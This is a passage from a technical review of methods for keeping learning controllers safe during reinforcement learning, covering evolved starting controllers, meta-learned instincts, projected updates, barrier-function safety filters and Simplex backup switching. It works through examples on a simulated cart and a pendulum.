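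3. Limit the size of each update. Near the limit, lowering k₂ by 0.01 adds about 0.15 percentage points of overshoot. A controller that is one point inside the limit can therefore afford a change of about 0.07.
4. Start with little exploration noise, and increase it only while the measured margin allows.
5. Keep the constraint in the learner's objective, with a tighter limit than the real one. A linear penalty set at 10 percent would not prevent the first violation. With a limit of 8 percent and a weight of 1, steps of size 1 never take the overshoot beyond 8.6 percent.
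6. Record every violation and the smallest margin of every run, starting with the first update. Average reward is not enough, because in this example it improves as the controller becomes unsafe.
7. Decide in advance when to go back to θ₀. If the rule is to revert once half the margin is gone, the tracking-only learner has to stop after its fourth update, at 7.6 percent. Restarting it unchanged would lead to the same place, so the engineer has to change the objective or the step size first.

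The fifth step changes which controller the learner ends up with, while most of the others only slow the learner down or reveal problems sooner. Even with all seven steps, verifying each updated controller would take hundreds of new tests.

### Scoring the controller after it has learned

Evolution can also account for the learner by letting each candidate learn before scoring it. Grbic and Risi did this in 2020 with Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks (MLIN).

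Each candidate has two networks. The first is an ordinary controller, which the learner changes. The second, the instinct, changes only through evolution and stays fixed while the first one learns. The instinct produces a command of its own and a number s between 0 and 1 for each part of the command, and the system combines them:

final command = s · (controller's command) + (1 − s) · (instinct's command)

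If the controller outputs a movement of 0.08, the instinct outputs −0.10 and s is 0.25, the result is 0.02 − 0.075 = −0.055. The instinct can therefore reverse a movement as well as weaken it.

The task takes place on a simulated plane with four forbidden zones. An agent starts in the middle and must reach one of four goals, moving at most 0.1 along each axis per step. It senses its own position and the distance to nearby zones but not the goal, so it must learn from the reward where the goal is. The penalty for each step inside a forbidden zone is 10 points, far more than for being away from the goal.

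For each goal, a candidate explores for 2,000 steps, makes one PPO update, and then does a final run without noise. Its fitness combines the reward from that run with the penalties it collected while exploring. The program then restores the candidate's initial weights before the next goal. Evolution selects the instinct, the initial weights, the learning rate and the initial amount of exploration noise. With 480 candidates and four goals, one generation takes more than 3.8 million simulated steps.

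Grbic and Risi tested the result by letting agents explore for about 4,000 steps and make one update. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. Goal scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Goal score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| MLIN | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved start without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Learning from random weights | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| MLIN with its instinct switched off | −8.2 | 8.6 |
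| MLIN's instinct with a random controller | −13.7 | 33.4 |

The version without an instinct had as few violations as MLIN. The low number therefore seems to come mainly from penalising violations during exploration, while the instinct let the agent reach its goals as well. Without an instinct, evolution may have been able to avoid the zones only by making the agent explore too cautiously.

The last row shows that the instinct does not make every controller safe. It more than halved a random controller's violations, but 33.4 is still far from safe. The two networks had evolved together, and each worked much worse without the other.

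If the search put every candidate for the cart through eight tracking-only updates and penalized any violation along the way, it would choose a starting k₂ of about 2.76 instead of the value on the limit. The starting controller and its eight successors would then all be safe, but a ninth update would produce an unsafe one. The score covers only as many updates as the search simulates, and Grbic and Risi simulated one per goal. They also tested the agents on the same four goals and forbidden zones used during evolution, so the experiment doesn't show how well the instinct would work with a new hazard or over a long period of learning.

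### Projecting each update onto a safe set

A learner can also check each update before accepting it. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, call their version SCPO. It starts from parameters that satisfy the constraints and treats every update as follows:

1. It computes the ordinary gradient update.
2. It runs the updated controller on a fixed set of safety-critical scenarios and measures every constraint.
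3. From this result and those of recent updates, it estimates which combinations of the updates would be safe. It chooses the one closest to the ordinary update.
4. It tests the chosen update on the same scenarios. If a constraint fails, it makes the estimate more cautious and chooses again.

The estimate in the third step relies on the condition

g(θ) + ∇g(θ) · Δθ + (ℓ/2)‖Δθ‖² ≤ 0

where g is the constraint score, Δθ the update and ℓ a limit on how sharply g can curve. Since ∇g is unknown, SCPO replaces it with a cautious estimate from the measured updates. The last term grows with the square of the step, so the method trusts its estimate only for small changes.

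Projection can preserve some of the improvement that rejecting a step would lose. Suppose the learner can change both of the cart's gains and starts at the limit of 10 percent overshoot. The ordinary step raises k₁ by 0.074 and lowers k₂ by 0.036, which increases the overshoot. Projection replaces it with the closest step along the limit, which raises k₁ by 0.058 and k₂ by 0.017. The cart responds faster and brakes harder, so the overshoot stays at 10 percent, and tracking improves about 55 percent as much as it would with the unsafe step.

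Cao and colleagues tested SCPO on a simulated double integrator, which, like the bare cart, has a position, a speed and a force. They trained the controller to imitate a deliberately bad expert, whose erratic commands made it unstable from many starting states. The learned controller became more like the expert but could still reach the target from the states where the original safe controller could. In a separate curve-fitting test, a penalty with a weight of 1 left the output outside its limit in places, while projection kept it inside.

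The guarantee covers only the scenarios in the test set. The second step also runs the ordinary update before anyone knows whether it is safe. On a real machine this could cause the failure that the projection is meant to prevent, so the method needs a reliable simulator.

### A residual network that starts at zero

Cao and colleagues combine projection with a residual controller whose fixed part is certified. The weights in the network's final layer start at zero, so at first the combined controller behaves exactly like the certified one. The network stays off close to the target.

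This gives a safe first step without any search, but the zero start places no restriction on what the network learns later. A cap on its output does. Take the cart with k₂ = 2.76, which overshoots by 5 percent and has 5 cm of margin in a 1 m step from rest. The largest displacement that an extra force of up to c newtons can cause, whatever its timing, is

c · (1/4) · (1 + 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.276c metres

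If the network can add at most 0.18 newtons, the displacement stays below 5 cm. The cart then stays within its limit in this scenario regardless of what the network has learned, even if its output includes exploration noise. However, with so little force, the network can improve tracking only slightly.

The evolved controller can be the fixed part, while a new network learns the correction. The calculation still depends on the model, as the crash of the residual quadrotor controller in *Micro Neural Policies* suggests. If the fixed part is unstable on the real machine, a small correction will probably not stabilize it.

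### Safety filters

A common type of safety filter uses a barrier function h and makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition.

In the earlier example, the cart was at 0.20 m, moving outwards at 1 m/s, and the controller's command of −4 newtons failed the condition. With the same barrier function and γ = 0.1, the filter changes the command to about −4.75 newtons. It would have left a command of −6 newtons unchanged.

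*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combined such a filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In one task, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 percent, so the program learned the model's error from data and allowed for the remaining uncertainty. With the filter, both algorithms kept the pendulum within the safe range throughout learning, whereas both violated the limit severely without it.

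In a second task, a simulated car had to save fuel while staying at least 2 m from the cars ahead and behind. Without the filter, almost all trials ended in collisions, even late in training. The filter prevented all violations of the distance limit, even though DDPG never learned to drive well.

The method of Cheng and colleagues needs a valid safe set, meaning a set of states within which some permitted command can always keep the system. Without one, the system can reach states where the filter has no safe command to choose.

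Filters also make learning harder. In the cart example, the filter turns −4, 0 and +10 newtons into the same −4.75. All three proposals produce the same motion and reward, so the learner gets no signal that −4 was nearly right and +10 badly wrong. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, which here is 0.75, 4.75 or 14.75 newtons.

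The effect depends on where the filter is placed. If the learner treats the filter as part of the machine, its critic can partly learn the filter's effect. If the learner calculates gradients through the filter, part of the gradient vanishes wherever the filter intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm in the second arrangement, but that this arrangement could match or outperform the first with suitable remedies.

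A filter can also stop a system from reaching its target. For example, a robot may drive straight at a round obstacle with its target directly behind it. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle, and if nothing is left, the robot stops there permanently. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) trained the controller and the filter's settings together to avoid this. In a simulation with five obstacles, the original controller and filter had three stopping points that attracted nearby runs. After training, some stopping points remained, but they no longer attracted the system, and every sampled run reached the target.

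Their training method also ensures that the controller would be stable without the filter after every update, provided it was stable at the start. It lets the margin of each stability condition shrink by at most a fixed fraction per update, as a barrier condition limits how fast h can fall per time step. The experiments used a point moving on a plane, and the guarantee covers only linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not extend to a neural controller for a quadrotor.

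Tuning the filter can itself be risky. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* that a filter can degrade a well-tuned controller. They tune both with a search meant to try only settings that are probably safe. For a constraint g ≤ 0, a cautious search should accept a setting only if the upper end of its estimate of g is below zero. The printed formula uses the lower end, which would admit settings that are probably unsafe. Anyone who implements the method should check that sign first.

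### Switching to a backup controller

In the Simplex architecture, a monitor can take control away from the learner instead of correcting single commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* applied it to a real rotary pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pole hinged at its end. The main controller was a neural network with 769 parameters, evolved with CMA-ES in a simulator. The backup was a simple linear controller.

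The researchers estimated the set of states from which the backup can recover as an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1. The monitor calculates xᵀPx for the current state every 2 milliseconds, and the backup takes over if the value reaches 1. The network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1, about a third of the distance from the centre to the edge. This gap prevents rapid switching back and forth. The backup also takes over if the network's command arrives late. In one test, a strong push drove the pendulum towards instability while the network was in control, and the backup brought it back.

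The monitor checks the current state, but a guarantee would require it to predict the next one. For example, when the bare cart is at 0.25 m and moving outwards at 1.4 m/s, full braking can just keep it inside 0.35 m. If the learner pushes outwards with 10 newtons for a single 0.02-second step, the cart reaches 0.28 m and 1.6 m/s. The backup then brakes fully, but the cart doesn't stop until about 0.41 m.

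The researchers left the prediction out because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the model's parameters by 5 percent and found no unrecoverable state among the points they sampled on the ellipsoid's edge, though they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee.

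The paper lists fine-tuning a network on the physical system as a use of the architecture, but the network it describes in the pendulum experiments was trained only in simulation. A network that is still learning changes its commands over time and may explore on purpose, so it is more likely than a fixed one to make the sudden moves that the missing prediction would catch.

### What the evolved start still adds

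Cheng and colleagues showed that a valid filter can keep even an untrained controller safe. The filter then prevents violations whether or not the learner starts from the evolved controller, but that starting point can still affect how well the system works and how fast it learns.

In their pendulum task, the first controller kept pushing the pendulum outwards and the filter corrected it only as much as necessary, so the pendulum stayed near the edge of the safe range. By the end of training, the filter had become inactive. A learner that starts from a controller that already respects the limit should need few corrections from the beginning. It would then learn from the results of its own commands, with little aliasing, and the system would depend less on the accuracy of the filter's model.

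| Protection during learning | What it needs beforehand | Main weakness | What an evolved start adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected updates | a feasible start and a simulator | covers only the tested scenarios | the feasible start, if no certified controller exists |
| Capped residual network | a safe fixed controller and a model | little room to improve | a fixed controller with better tracking |
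| Safety filter | a valid safe set and a model with error limits | can hide information from the learner or trap the system | fewer corrections |
| Backup switching | a backup and the set of states it can recover from | can react too late without a prediction | fewer switches |

Projection gains the most from starting with the evolved controller, because it needs a feasible starting point. However, the stability guarantee of Cao and colleagues also requires a Lyapunov function for the initial controller. An ordinary evolutionary search does not produce one, but Verdier and Mazo's search evolves the controller and its Lyapunov function together.

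After learning begins, a stored copy of the evolved controller θ₀ can also serve as the backup in a Simplex arrangement, provided that engineers have tested it from the states in which it would have to take over. Those states may lie well outside the ones used to score it during the search, because the monitor switches to the backup only when the learner's controller has brought the system close to a limit.
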